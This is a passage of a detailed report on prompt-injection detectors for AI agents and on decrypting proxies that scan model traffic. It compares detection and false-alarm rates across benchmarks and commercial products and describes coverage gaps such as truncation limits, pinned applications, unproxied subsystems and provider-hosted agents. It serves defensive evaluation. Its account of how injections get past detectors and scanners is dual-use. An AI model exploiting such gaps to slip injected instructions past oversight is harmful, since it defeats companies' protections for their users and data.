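| Secret and link checks | The outgoing text or address, and rules about destinations | The agent's software, a gateway or a decrypting proxy |

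A network scanner can easily run a phrase list or a classifier, but these methods use the least context. It can run a judge if it can find the user's request in the traffic, which it usually cannot do on the connection to a tool.

A scanner cannot read the activations of a model that runs on the provider's computers, because they are not part of the traffic. But it could run a small open model on a copy of the conversation and probe that model instead. Dong and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-8B, using conversations that other models had produced. The probe on Qwen3-8B did about as well as the probes built for those models, so a company may be able to use this method with a closed model. The company would still need the unencrypted conversation and a computer powerful enough to run a second language model on every request.

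## How many injections do detectors catch, and how much harmless content do they block?

In the most detailed recent comparison, detectors set to a 1% false alarm rate caught between 0.5% and 82.2% of the injections in one set of simulated agent tasks. The detector that did best on a well-known older benchmark caught almost none of these injections. A published score is therefore a poor guide to how a detector will perform in a particular company. Even a 1% false alarm rate can be too high for an agent that reads many texts.

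### Two error rates and one threshold

The detection rate is the share of injected texts that a detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. A company can lower the detector's threshold to catch more injections, but the detector will then also block more harmless text.

The trade-off was steep when Liu tested PIGuard, an open classifier, on tool outputs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel and banking tasks. At the default threshold of 0.5, PIGuard flagged 73.1% of the injected outputs and 20.0% of the harmless ones. When Liu raised the threshold until PIGuard flagged only 1% of the harmless outputs, it caught only 2.1% of the injected ones, because many harmless outputs scored just as high.

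AUROC, a common summary measure, hides this problem. It is the probability that a detector gives a random injected text a higher score than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. On these outputs, PIGuard had an AUROC of 0.83 and a judge based on the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B had 0.90, but at a 1% false-positive rate PIGuard caught 2.1% of the injections and the judge caught 57.4%. Buyers should ask for the detection rate at a stated low false-positive rate.

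### Fifteen detectors and two judges

To measure false positives, Liu needed tool outputs that were certain to be harmless. AgentDojo includes the sequence of tool calls that solves each task, so Liu ran those calls without a language model or any attack and recorded the outputs. This gave 339 harmless outputs from 97 tasks. The same procedure gave 1,533 from 675 tasks on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline.

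To produce the injected outputs, Liu placed AgentDojo's own attacks in the simulated data and repeated the same calls. Liu counted an output as injected if it differed from the clean version. Searching for the attack text had mislabelled some injected outputs as harmless, because AgentDojo changes the line breaks when it formats an output. τ-bench has no attacks of its own, so Liu added 62 published attacks to product names, which a marketplace seller could write. A third test used BIPIA, a widely cited benchmark that inserts attacks into emails, tables and answers to programming questions.

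The table shows nine of the fifteen detectors and both judges. The columns on harmless outputs use each detector's default threshold. A task counts as stopped if the detector flagged at least one of the task's harmless outputs. The columns on injections use the threshold that gave 1% false positives on that benchmark.

| Detector | AgentDojo: harmless outputs flagged | AgentDojo: tasks stopped | τ-bench: harmless outputs flagged | τ-bench: tasks stopped | AgentDojo: injections caught | τ-bench: injections caught | BIPIA: injections caught |
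|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.6% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 46.2% | 67.7% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 60.9% | 60.8% | 31.7% |
| JasperLS | 78.5% | 97.9% | 93.1% | 99.6% | 23.4% | 18.7% | 4.9% |
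| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 4.4% | 6.7% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 20.9% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 80.3% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Judge (Qwen2.5-7B) | – | – | 4.4% | 9.0% | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| Judge (Llama-3.1-8B) | – | – | 5.4% | 9.6% | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of the harmless AgentDojo outputs, enough to stop 69.1% of the tasks. On ordinary text, it flagged only 1.2% of business emails and 0.5% of web pages. A company that tested it only on those would not have discovered that it blocks records and confirmations.

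Horizon-Labs and Wolf Defender each caught more than 70% of the injections on both agent benchmarks, with few or no false alarms. The two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught between 58% and 69%. The judges did not beat the best small classifiers, although they were given the user's request and were many times larger.

Detection rankings barely carried over from one benchmark to another. AgentDojo and BIPIA ranked pairs of detectors in the same order about half the time, as would be expected by chance (a Kendall rank correlation of 0.01). The two agent benchmarks ranked roughly 64% of pairs in the same order, which could still be chance with only fifteen detectors. Rankings by false-positive rate were much more stable, with about 83% of pairs in the same order, so a detector that blocks too many harmless outputs for one agent will probably do the same for another.

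### Why good scores did not carry over

Liu traced PIGuard's uneven results to its published training data, which included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, such as whole emails with and without attacks. None of the attacks in Liu's main BIPIA test appeared in those inputs, so PIGuard had not simply memorised them. But the test attacks came from the same source as the training attacks and were placed in the same kinds of text, so the 95.1% measures performance on familiar material.

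The training data also contained 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu used on τ-bench, but as short prompts, not inside tool outputs. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the tool outputs containing one of those 53 attacks and 55.8% of those containing one of the other nine, so training on an attack's wording did not help when the surrounding text was unfamiliar.

By contrast, an audit of five of Horizon-Labs's training datasets found none of the attacks from the three benchmarks, yet the detector led on both agent benchmarks. Its developers had trained it on documents and tool responses with planted instructions, so its training data resembled the test inputs in form even though the attacks were new. Liu could audit only these two detectors and searched only for exact copies, so the explanation is less certain for the other thirteen.

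This matters because buyers use such scores. Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* compared nine open detectors in 2025. According to Liu, the comparison used BIPIA's email and table tasks and concluded that PIGuard detects indirect injection effectively. That result was correct for BIPIA, but it would have misled a company whose agent reads bank records. Mozilla.ai did warn of critical gaps in protecting tool calls.

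Consistent results on two benchmarks may not extend to a third. *WebAgentGuard* (2026) reports that, in a test with web agents, the larger Prompt Guard 2 model caught only 2.06% of attacks and half of its alarms were false. The paper presents a competing detector, but its choice of test alone cannot explain such a large drop from 58% or more.

Words typical of injections can also set off false alarms. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the guard model Granite flagged 1.77% of harmless prompts with one such word and 10.62% of those with three. Another model, LLaDA-Guard, flagged none, so these false alarms are avoidable. A security team that asks an agent to summarise articles about prompt injection would want to check its detector for them.

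### Attack goals and missing labels

The AgentDojo injections all try to make the agent do something consequential. BIPIA also includes injections that distort the answer to the user's question and injections that ask for an unrelated, harmless task. Only PIGuard, which was trained on BIPIA data, caught most of the unrelated tasks (93%). The next best detector caught 39%, and the others caught 20% or less.

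An injection that makes an agent do an unrelated, harmless task may only waste an employee's time. One that distorts the agent's answers can do more damage, for instance if a supplier's document changes how the agent compares bids. Sheltron caught 87% of the injections that alter answers but only 16% of one class of malicious code. The Qwen judge caught 1% of those injections and 61% of that code. A company could run both, but it would then get false alarms from both.

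A text's format and source label also affect how often detectors flag it falsely. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's records, PIGuard's false-positive rate at the default threshold fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, with almost no change in detection. Even without the field names, PIGuard was poorly matched to AgentDojo and caught only 3.0% of its injections at a 1% false-positive rate. Sheltron, which accepts a label for a text's source, flagged 4.4% of τ-bench's harmless outputs when they were labeled "tool result" and 85.6% when they were labeled "other". A network scanner often has no such label.

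### How far the results can be trusted

Both agent benchmarks are simulations with tidy synthetic records. Real web pages and long documents are messier, so the exact rates in a company will differ. Liu also chose where to put the attacks in τ-bench, and other detectors might have done better if the attacks had been placed elsewhere, such as in customer reviews.

The 1% threshold gives the detectors an advantage, because Liu set it on the same harmless outputs used to score them, whereas a company has to set its threshold before the traffic arrives. The threshold also depends on very few outputs, since 1% of the 585 harmless outputs in the AgentDojo detection test is fewer than six. Because of a few high-scoring harmless outputs, the Llama judge's result of 55.3% has a 95% confidence interval from 26.6% to 75.2%.

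All the attacks were fixed in advance and not adapted to the detector under test, so Liu treats the detection rates as upper bounds. The false-positive rates do not have this weakness because they do not depend on an attacker.

### Why 1% can be too many false alarms

Suppose that one tool output in 10,000 contains an injection, and that a detector catches 80% of injections and flags 1% of harmless outputs. The one in 10,000 is only an illustration. For every 10,000 outputs, the company can expect 0.8 real alarms and about 100 false ones. The share of alarms that are real is

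$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f} = \frac{0.0001 \times 0.8}{0.0001 \times 0.8 + 0.9999 \times 0.01} \approx 0.8\%$$

where *π* is the share of outputs that contain an injection, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate. If an employee needs five minutes to check an alarm, 10,000 outputs create more than eight hours of work, nearly all of it on harmless text. People who find nothing wrong in a hundred alarms may well stop looking carefully.

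Raising the detection rate would hardly help, since even with perfect detection only about 1% of alarms would be real. For half of the alarms to be real at 80% detection, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.008%, or one harmless output in 12,500. The share of real alarms also depends on how common attacks are. If an attacker floods the company and one output in a hundred contains an injection, about 45% of alarms are real at the original 1% false-positive rate.

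The company could save its staff the work by having software drop every flagged output, but false alarms would then interrupt harmless tasks. If each harmless task involves 20 tool outputs and the errors are independent, the formula given earlier for repeated attacks shows that a 1% false-positive rate would interrupt about 18% of these tasks.

Liu's measurements allow a rough check of the independence assumption. The AgentDojo tasks averaged 3.5 outputs, and the formula predicts that about 71% of tasks would stop with either ProtectAI v2 or PIGuard. The measured rates were 69.1% for ProtectAI v2 and 59.8% for PIGuard, whose rate was probably lower than predicted because false alarms tended to occur together in the same tasks. The formula can therefore overstate how many tasks stop, but more than half still stopped with both detectors.

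A detector that checks 20 outputs per task would need a false-positive rate below about 0.05% to interrupt fewer than 1% of tasks. Horizon-Labs flagged 0.7% of τ-bench's 1,533 harmless outputs, a rate that would interrupt about 13% of such tasks. Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of them, but its true rate could still be as high as 0.2%, which would interrupt about 4% of tasks.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* warns that such interruptions can go unnoticed. For example, an agent that never receives a blocked email may give a confident summary that omits it.

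False alarms do less harm when the response to them is milder. Dong and colleagues' probe, described earlier, triggered only a warning in the model's reasoning, so a false alarm need not end the task. A company might also use a low threshold for logging and a higher one for blocking. It could reserve the strictest checks for agents that can make payments or send data outside the company.

### Commercial products

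Companies often buy their detectors from cloud providers and security firms, but there is less independent evidence about these products. Liu tested none of them. Agent Security Index's *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails*, a directory updated on 20 November 2026, lists 17 products, 12 of them commercial or cloud services. The directory's laboratory tests of Amazon's, Microsoft's and Cloudflare's products were still pending.

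The most useful test by researchers with no ties to detector vendors is *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), which compared 33 systems. On two public collections of prompt injections, the commercial product Lakera Guard caught 95.6% of attacks and flagged 14.4% of harmless prompts. PIGuard caught 92.1% of attacks and flagged only 0.3% of harmless prompts. The best general-purpose model caught 69.2% of attacks, but the comparison is unfair to general-purpose models because Waibl and colleagues asked them whether a prompt was harmful, not whether it contained an injection.

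Lakera Guard also flagged 20.3% of 300 plainly harmless everyday requests. The test measured harmful-content filtering, but this is the more worrying figure for a company because the requests did not resemble attacks. It flagged 81.9% of harmless questions wrapped in known jailbreak techniques. Waibl and colleagues count those alarms as errors because the questions themselves are innocent. But a company might reasonably want to know that someone is trying such techniques, so the 81.9% should not be read as an error rate for normal business text.

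Waibl and colleagues tested detectors on prompts, not on agents' tool outputs. This difference can matter a lot, since PIGuard scored 92.1% in their test but 2.1% on AgentDojo. Lakera Guard's 95.6% may therefore not apply to an agent that reads customer records.

*A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared four commercial products on 1,018 texts. People had labelled 852 of the texts for blocking and 166 as harmless.

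| Product | Attacks and harmful requests caught | Harmless texts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| DKnownAI Guard | 96.5% | 9.6% |
| Lakera Guard | 95.3% | 12.7% |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 87.2% | 10.2% |
| Azure Content Safety | 83.9% | 14.5% |

The evaluation comes from the company that makes DKnownAI Guard, which ranked first in both columns. It beat AWS on harmless texts by only one text out of 166. The collection also mixed prompt injections with requests for hateful or violent content, so the figures do not measure injection detection alone. The harmless texts were borderline cases from collections of attacks, so ordinary business text should cause fewer false alarms. Even so, Li and colleagues warn that blocking about 10% of harmless texts could disrupt legitimate use.

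Other vendors' figures also favour their own products. NeuralTrust claims that its model detects 99.8% of indirect injections with 0.6% false positives. On jailbreaks, it puts its product 18 percentage points ahead of Amazon's and 59 ahead of Microsoft's at matched false-positive rates. Those figures put Amazon 41 points ahead of Microsoft, whereas the gap between them was about three points in DKnownAI's test. The two tests used different attacks, and DKnownAI did not match the false-positive rates, but the discrepancy shows how much a ranking depends on who designs the test.

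Lakera advertises a score of 97.7% on a benchmark called PINT. In autumn 2025, before either of the 2026 tests, it also announced a model with 60% fewer false positives and calibration for individual customers. Neither claim explains the false alarms that Waibl and colleagues measured. They used the default settings, so a customer with a calibrated version might get better results, but this would need testing on that customer's own traffic.

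False alarms may be a particular problem for coding agents. Unit 42 compared the built-in filters of commercial AI platforms and found that they varied widely in their ability to stop attacks and often blocked harmless requests to review code. Some detectors can mistake code for an attack because it contains commands and unusual punctuation.

Newer models can do very well on fixed tests. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) examined fast models built to return a decision. On injections that people had written for an online game, three of the larger models caught between 96% and 99% at a 1% false-positive rate. The smallest models did much worse, and one missed 89% of attacks at its default threshold. The test included only 150 harmless texts, too few to establish a false-positive rate low enough for a busy agent, because even a model that flagged none of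 them could have a true rate of up to 2.4%.

### Attackers who adapt to the detector

A criminal who knows which detector a company uses can keep revising an attack until it gets through. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences, including four detectors, against attackers who adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, although the developers of most had reported success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors a useful but limited part of a broader defence, because detectors are easy to install and can block unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. The researchers do not think adding more detectors solves the underlying problem.

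The researchers assumed attackers with ample computing power because they wanted to find out whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing it would take. Their figures therefore do not predict how often an ordinary criminal would succeed. The agents they attacked also used models from 2025 or earlier, and some newer models resist injections much better. The results do show that the limits of fixed benchmarks described earlier for models also apply to detectors.

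OpenAI is similarly sceptical of placing a filter between an agent and the outside world, a method it calls "AI firewalling". It says such systems do not usually catch fully developed attacks, though it gives no detection rates. A detector could still considerably reduce the number of successful attacks if most attackers send the same crude text to thousands of companies, but it would be less useful against an attacker who targets a specific company.

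### Measuring false alarms in a company's own traffic

A company can measure a detector's false alarms before buying it, though not its detection rate against attacks that nobody has written yet. Liu recommends testing on the agent's own tool outputs and counting the tasks that the detector would have stopped. The company could record the outputs of a few thousand routine tasks and run each candidate detector on them. To be reasonably confident that a detector's false-positive rate is below one in 2,000, it would need about 6,000 harmless outputs without an alarm.

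Checking a detector's decisions can be harder after installation, because contracts and privacy rules may forbid staff to read the emails and documents it has flagged or passed. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), who work at Microsoft, describe this in *CorrectGuard* as a gap between knowing what a detector decided and knowing whether it was right. They tested three open detectors on 13 collections of texts, which covered harmful content and jailbreaks as well as prompt injections. The detectors flagged 6% to 10% of the harmless texts and missed 46% to 59% of those they should have flagged.

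Faulkner and colleagues then had a second model estimate whether each of a detector's decisions was correct, so that no person had to read the text. Assuming that every decision by the weakest detector was correct would have been right 58% of the time. The best second model was right 84% of the time on kinds of text that were not in its examples.

The estimates were not accurate enough to replace human checks. Faulkner and colleagues had to set aside roughly half or more of the decisions, depending on the detector, to bring the error rate among the rest down to 15%. Some privacy rules bar software from reading the text. When the second model received only scrambled numerical fingerprints instead, its advantage over assuming every decision was right shrank to at most about three percentage points, and it disappeared for one detector.

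## How does a proxy decrypt and scan model traffic, and what does it not see?

A decrypting proxy can read encrypted model traffic because the employee's device accepts the proxy in place of the AI service. The proxy can scan a message only if the traffic reaches it, the sending software accepts the substitution, and the scanner can interpret the format. Global Secure Access, Microsoft's cloud service for carrying and controlling companies' internet traffic, is a useful example because Microsoft publishes its limits in some detail. The service includes the Prompt Shield scanner described earlier.

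### How TLS and certificates work

TLS encrypts a connection so that nobody along the route can read or alter the messages. It also uses certificates to let a device check that it has reached the right server. A certificate links a domain name to a public key and carries the signature of a certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for the link. The server proves that the certificate is its own by signing part of the exchange with the matching private key, which it never reveals.

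Every device holds a list of root certificates from the authorities it trusts. A root usually signs an intermediate certificate, which signs an individual site's certificate, called a leaf. The device accepts a leaf if the signatures lead back to a root on its list, the domain name matches and the certificate has not expired.

When an employee opens an AI website, the browser normally first sends the site's name unencrypted. The site returns its certificate, the browser checks it, and the two sides agree on a key that an eavesdropper cannot work out. A network device along the route can record which site the employee uses and how much data passes, but it cannot read the prompt. The device also cannot pose as the site, because no public authority should give it a certificate for somebody else's domain.

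### How the proxy takes the service's place

A company can add its own root certificate to the list of roots that its devices trust. The devices then accept any certificate whose signatures lead back to that root, even one for a domain the company does not own.

To set this up in Global Secure Access, an administrator generates a signing request, has the company's certificate authority sign it and uploads the resulting certificate, according to Microsoft's *Configure Transport Layer Security inspection settings*. This certificate is an intermediate that permits one more level of authority beneath it. Microsoft's service uses that level to create a second, short-lived intermediate, which signs leaf certificates for individual sites as needed. In August 2026 Microsoft added the option of a Microsoft-managed certificate, according to *Protect enterprise generative AI apps with prompt injection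 protection* (2026). Devices must trust the certificate in either case.

A prompt from an employee's computer then passes through these steps:

1. A program on the computer, the Global Secure Access client, sends the connection to one of Microsoft's data centres instead of directly to the AI service.
2. The proxy reads the site's name, creates a substitute certificate for it and presents that to the computer. The signatures lead back to a trusted root, so the computer accepts it.
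3. The proxy decrypts the request and compares its web address with the "conversation schemes" that an administrator has chosen. If one matches, the proxy extracts the text from the field where that application puts its prompts.
4. The proxy sends the text to a detector.
5. If the detector flags the text, the proxy blocks the request. Otherwise the proxy encrypts the request again and forwards it over its own connection to the AI service.
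6. The service's reply returns over that connection. The proxy decrypts it, can scan it if the product supports this, and encrypts it again for the employee's computer.

The employee probably wouldn't notice, but anyone who opens the certificate's details in the browser will see the name the company's administrator chose. Google Cloud's *TLS inspection overview* describes the same arrangement of two encrypted connections for its Secure Web Proxy.

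A proxy that decrypts traffic still has to be configured to scan it. In Microsoft's product, an administrator must write a prompt policy, give it at least one conversation scheme, link it to a security profile and assign that profile to users. Without a scheme, the proxy finds no prompt to check. According to Microsoft, the policy applies to no one until someone assigns the profile.

The traffic logs help administrators find some of these gaps. The logs record whether the proxy intercepted or bypassed each connection and whether the TLS setup succeeded. A company could use them to calculate the share of its connections to AI services that the proxy decrypts. But the logs cannot include traffic that never reached the proxy, and a connection marked as intercepted may still have carried a prompt in a format the scanner does not support.

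### What Microsoft's scanner covers

The Prompt Shield limits mentioned earlier come from documentation from December 2025, when the scanner was still in preview. It scanned only text in JSON-based applications, not files, and cut off prompts at 10,000 characters. It did not support Google's Gemini because Gemini's website encodes its requests differently.

Microsoft removed the preview notice on 8 April 2026, according to *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2026), and now calls the feature Prompt Injection Protection. As of 22 November, it still scanned only text prompts to JSON-based applications, and not files, according to *Microsoft Entra May 2026* (2026), a guide by the consultancy EPC Group that cites Microsoft's documentation as of that date. Gemini may no longer be excluded, because Nair's *How to Protect Generative AI Apps from Prompt Injection* lists it among the services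 that the product supports without custom settings.

The 10,000-character limit probably still applies, but this is less certain. EPC Group does not mention the limit. *Ai Prompt Injection Protection* (2026) shows that a mid-2026 edit to the documentation changed only a link. The August edit only added the new certificate option. A company that plans to scan long requests should confirm the limit with Microsoft.

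The choice of detector matters as much as these limits. Microsoft's *Protect enterprise generative AI applications with Prompt Shield (Preview)* says the scanner uses the jailbreak detection in Azure AI Content Safety, Microsoft's content-filtering service. That detector looks for attacks in a user's prompt, such as attempts to make the model ignore its rules. Microsoft has a separate check for instructions hidden in documents and emails. So even if the proxy extracts a payment note from the finance agent's request, it may send the note to a detector built for user prompts. In Liu's tests of other products, detectors that did well on prompts often did badly on tool outputs, so this one may not catch an attack in the note.

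Microsoft also limits how many requests the scanner will process and blocks any beyond a customer's limit, so requests don't go through unscanned when the scanner is busy. Copilot Studio does the opposite, as noted earlier. Microsoft's setup instructions don't state the limit. It would matter for agents because an agent may send dozens of requests for one task, while a person using a chatbot sends perhaps a few an hour.

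### How much of an agent's request fits in 10,000 characters

English text averages roughly four characters per token, so 10,000 characters is about 2,500 tokens, or four pages. This is ample for most questions that an employee types. It's less suitable for an employee who pastes in a 40-page contract and asks for a summary, since the scan would cover about a tenth of the text. For an agent, the share can be much smaller:

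| Text in the request | Approximate length in characters | Share within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A question of 300 words | 1,800 | 100% |
| 20,000 tokens | 80,000 | 12.5% |
| 100,000 tokens | 400,000 | 2.5% |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 4,000,000 | 0.25% |

Suppose the finance agent's request contains 4,000 characters of instructions, followed by 200 payment records of 200 characters each. If the administrator has set the scanner to read the whole conversation, it checks the instructions and the first 30 payments. It doesn't check the other 170 payments, 85% of the records, because they are beyond its limit.

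A scanner that reads only the first 10,000 characters of each request would miss the customer records and emails that the agent retrieves later in the task, even if every request includes the task's full history. Each request begins with the same text, so the scanner examines the same opening every time.

This calculation assumes that Microsoft shortens only the copy it sends to the detector and forwards the full request. The documentation says only that longer prompts are "truncated", but the assumption is reasonable because shortening the request itself would usually break the application. A company could test this with a long, harmless request before relying on the scanner.

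An administrator could instead set the scanner to read only the latest message. It would process less old text, but it would miss tool outputs that the application puts in other fields, and a single long document could still exceed the limit.

### What other vendors cover

Cisco documents broader coverage than Microsoft. Its network service, Secure Access, applies what Cisco calls AI guardrails to both prompts and responses. Cisco's *Security Guardrail* describes one against prompt injection, meant to keep a prompt from making a model delete critical data or expose sensitive data. Cisco employee roipaz writes in a post that the company has extended the guardrails to files that employees upload to AI applications, which would include the supplier's contract that Microsoft's prompt scanner leaves out. But roipaz mainly presents the extension as a way to stop confidential data from leaving,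 so a buyer would still need to find out how well it detects injected instructions inside a file.

Microsoft's network content filter can also block uploaded files by type or send them to Purview, the company's data-protection product, which looks for confidential information. An injected instruction in a supplier's contract is not confidential information, so it would not by itself trigger this check.

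Cloudflare's proxy is also mainly a tool for monitoring employees' use of AI. Cloudflare says a company that turns on decryption can review prompts and responses to learn which AI tools its staff use, how they use them and what information they share. The company can also check for sensitive data and log the prompts. These functions address a problem for security teams, but a record of what employees typed is not evidence that the product can recognise an injection in an email.

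Buyers comparing these products need to ask separately about prompts, replies, uploaded files and tool outputs, because a product described as "AI traffic inspection" may check only one of them.

### Why streamed replies force a choice

An application normally sends its request in one piece, so a proxy can hold the request until the detector has finished, and the only added delay is the detector's processing time. With a streamed reply, the proxy must either pass on the pieces immediately or hold them until the reply is complete.

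Suppose a model generates a 600-token reply at 60 tokens a second. If the proxy holds the whole reply to scan it, the employee waits ten seconds plus the scan time.

The proxy can compromise by holding and checking 50 tokens at a time. Each batch takes less than a second to arrive, but the detector may need several batches to recognise a problem. The proxy could scan each new batch together with everything before it, at the cost of processing the early text repeatedly. With *n* batches of *b* tokens each, the detector processes

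$$b + 2b + \dots + nb = \frac{b\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens in total. For 12 batches of 50 tokens, that is 3,900 tokens, or 6.5 times the length of the reply. Adding only a little of the previous batch would be much cheaper, but the detector could then miss a connection between distant parts of the text. And even with the full history, the proxy can stop only the batches it has not yet forwarded.

A warning at the end of a reply comes too late for some attacks. If an injected instruction makes the model put private data into the address of an image, the application may load the image as soon as the address is complete, which sends the data out even if the proxy blocks the rest of the reply. The proxy also has to join the reply's fragments before scanning them, because an address or an account number can be split between two of them.

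A better compromise is for the proxy to let ordinary text through and hold only proposed tool calls. An agent normally cannot run a call until the last fragment arrives, so holding it adds only the time needed to check it. OpenAI measured a median of 1.5 seconds for its own judge, and at that speed the checks would add 30 seconds to a task with 20 calls. That delay may be acceptable for an agent that works unattended. The proxy must also be able to recognise a tool call in each provider's stream.

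Microsoft's setup instructions cover how to locate the prompt in a request but include no setting for checking replies or handling streams. The product can apparently detect where responses begin and end, since the overview of conversation schemes mentions these boundaries, but Microsoft describes blocking only prompts. A company should therefore not rely on this scanner to stop harmful tool calls.

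### Software that rejects the substitute certificate

Some applications accept only particular certificates or keys for their own service, even if the device trusts others. Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions for Transport Layer Security inspection* explains that this practice, called certificate pinning, protects users from attackers who intercept connections. A company's proxy intercepts connections in the same way, so the application rejects the proxy's certificate, and the connection fails.

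The company then has to exempt that application from decryption or stop using the application. Microsoft says many mobile applications use pinning and advises companies to test their critical applications before turning on decryption. Web browsers generally accept a root installed by the company. Some programming tools keep their own lists of trusted roots, so an administrator may have to add the company's root there before a coding agent will work through the proxy.

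Microsoft also maintains a list of destinations that Global Secure Access never decrypts, because they use pinning or are otherwise incompatible. The list includes Dropbox, DocuSign, Zoom, WhatsApp and Microsoft Graph. Graph matters most for office agents, because software uses it to read mail, calendars and files in Microsoft 365. If an agent on an employee's computer fetches a supplier's email through Graph, the proxy does not decrypt that connection. The scanner may still check the email when the agent includes it in a request to the model, if it covers that request and the email is within the scanner's length limit.

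Newer connection features can also prevent decryption. Global Secure Access must read the site's name at the start of a connection to create a matching certificate, so it cannot support Encrypted Client Hello, a TLS feature that hides the name. It also does not support HTTP/2, a newer version of the web's basic protocol, while decrypting. Most sites fall back to the older version and still work. Sites that require HTTP/2 do not load unless an administrator exempts them from decryption, and traffic to exempt sites is not scanned.

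### Traffic the product does not carry

A proxy cannot decrypt a connection that takes another route. Microsoft's *Known limitations for Global Secure Access* lists several kinds of internet traffic that the product leaves out:

- **QUIC.** Many websites and browsers use this faster alternative to the usual combination of TCP and TLS. The product does not carry QUIC traffic to the public internet. Administrators can turn QUIC off on company devices, and browsers then use a connection that the product supports.
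- **IPv6.** The client carries only traffic that uses the older type of internet address, IPv4. Traffic with the newer type goes directly to the network. Microsoft recommends setting devices to prefer IPv4.
- **Unusual ports.** The product assumes that web traffic uses the two standard port numbers. A model server that a company runs itself may well use a different one.
- **Virtual machines and Linux subsystems.** The client carries only the traffic of the system on which it is installed. It does not carry traffic from the Windows Subsystem for Linux, which lets developers run Linux programs on a Windows computer.

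The entry on Linux subsystems matters to companies that use coding agents, because developers often run their tools in them. A security team might count a developer's computer as covered because the client is installed, even though the coding agent's requests bypass the client.

The scanner also has stricter requirements than the rest of the service. Global Secure Access has clients for phones, tablets and Macs, but EPC Group's November account lists a managed Windows device with the client as a requirement for scanning prompts. An agent running unattended on a company's Linux server has no such client. The company can send a whole office's traffic to Microsoft without installing clients, but the rules that assign security profiles to users apply only on devices with a client. Microsoft's documented way of assigning a prompt policy depends on those rules, so it would not cover the server.

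Microsoft advertises "consistent protection across all AI apps, agents, and LLMs", but the documented requirements describe a narrower product that scans what employees type on company Windows computers. That is sensible, though many of the agents that can do the most damage run elsewhere.

### Agents and tools on a provider's computers

When a provider hosts an agent, most of the agent's work happens outside the customer's network. An employee might ask a hosted assistant to go through the morning's email and update the sales records. The request and the final answer cross the company's proxy, but the provider's computers may fetch the emails from a cloud mailbox, run the model and change the records in another cloud service without sending any of that data through the company's network. An injection in one of the emails could do its harm entirely through traffic between those services,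 which the proxy never receives.

The same gap exists for tools that a provider runs on behalf of an agent elsewhere, such as Anthropic's web search.

Some platforms let customers recover part of this traffic, but only through connections the provider chooses to offer. According to *Control 1.29*, an implementation guide for financial firms, administrators can route the web traffic of agents built in Copilot Studio through Global Secure Access. They have to turn this on for each environment or group of environments. The guide describes filters based on web addresses and site categories, which can keep an agent away from a forbidden site but do not search a permitted page for injected instructions. Journey of the Geek's *Microsoft Foundry* describes a feature that sends model requests from agents hosted in Microsoft's Foundry service through the customer's own gateway.

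For a company that uses Global Secure Access, the location of an agent therefore determines much of what the proxy can inspect:

| Where the agent runs | Its requests to an outside model | Its traffic with tools |
|---|---|---|
| An employee's Windows computer with the client | The proxy can decrypt them, and can scan them if their format is supported | The proxy can decrypt it, except for exempt destinations such as Microsoft Graph |
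| The Linux subsystem on that computer | The client does not carry them | The client does not carry it |
| A company server without the client | The documented prompt policy does not apply | The documented prompt policy does not apply |
| Copilot Studio | Microsoft's service makes them outside the company's network | Administrators can route web traffic through the proxy |
| Another provider's cloud | They do not cross the company's network | It crosses the company's network only if the tool is there |

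### Stored conversations and encrypted content

Even a request that crosses the proxy may contain only part of what the model will process. If an application relies on the conversation history that OpenAI stores, the proxy receives only the new tool output and an identifier, and it cannot use the identifier to retrieve the rest of the conversation.

The request is shorter, so the new tool output is more likely to fit within a limit such as 10,000 characters, and a phrase list or small classifier can check it as usual. But if a judge needs to know what the user asked for, the proxy would have to store past conversations and match them to identifiers. It would then hold a large archive of the company's model traffic.

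Providers also encrypt some of the content they return with a key that only they hold, so a proxy that removes the TLS encryption still cannot read it. In 2025 Anthropic's web search returned the text of the pages it found as encrypted data, which an application had to send back to continue the conversation. A scanner might therefore receive a page's address and title but not the paragraph containing an injection. OpenAI offered similar encryption for a model's reasoning, so that customers who did not want OpenAI to store their conversations could keep the reasoning themselves without being able to read it.

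## What does decrypting model traffic cost in security, privacy and reliability?

A decrypting proxy controls the encryption of every connection it handles and holds readable copies of prompts, documents and sometimes access keys. Such interception often weakened the encryption in the largest study of it, though the data are from 2015 and 2016. In 2026 attackers broke into several AI gateways, which hold similar material. A company that decrypts traffic also takes on legal duties to the people whose messages it can read, and it must decide what happens to its agents when the scanner fails.

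### How interception weakened encryption

An employee's browser depends on a decrypting proxy to check the AI service's certificate and negotiate encryption with the service. If the proxy accepts a forged certificate, the browser still shows a secure connection because the proxy's certificate is valid.

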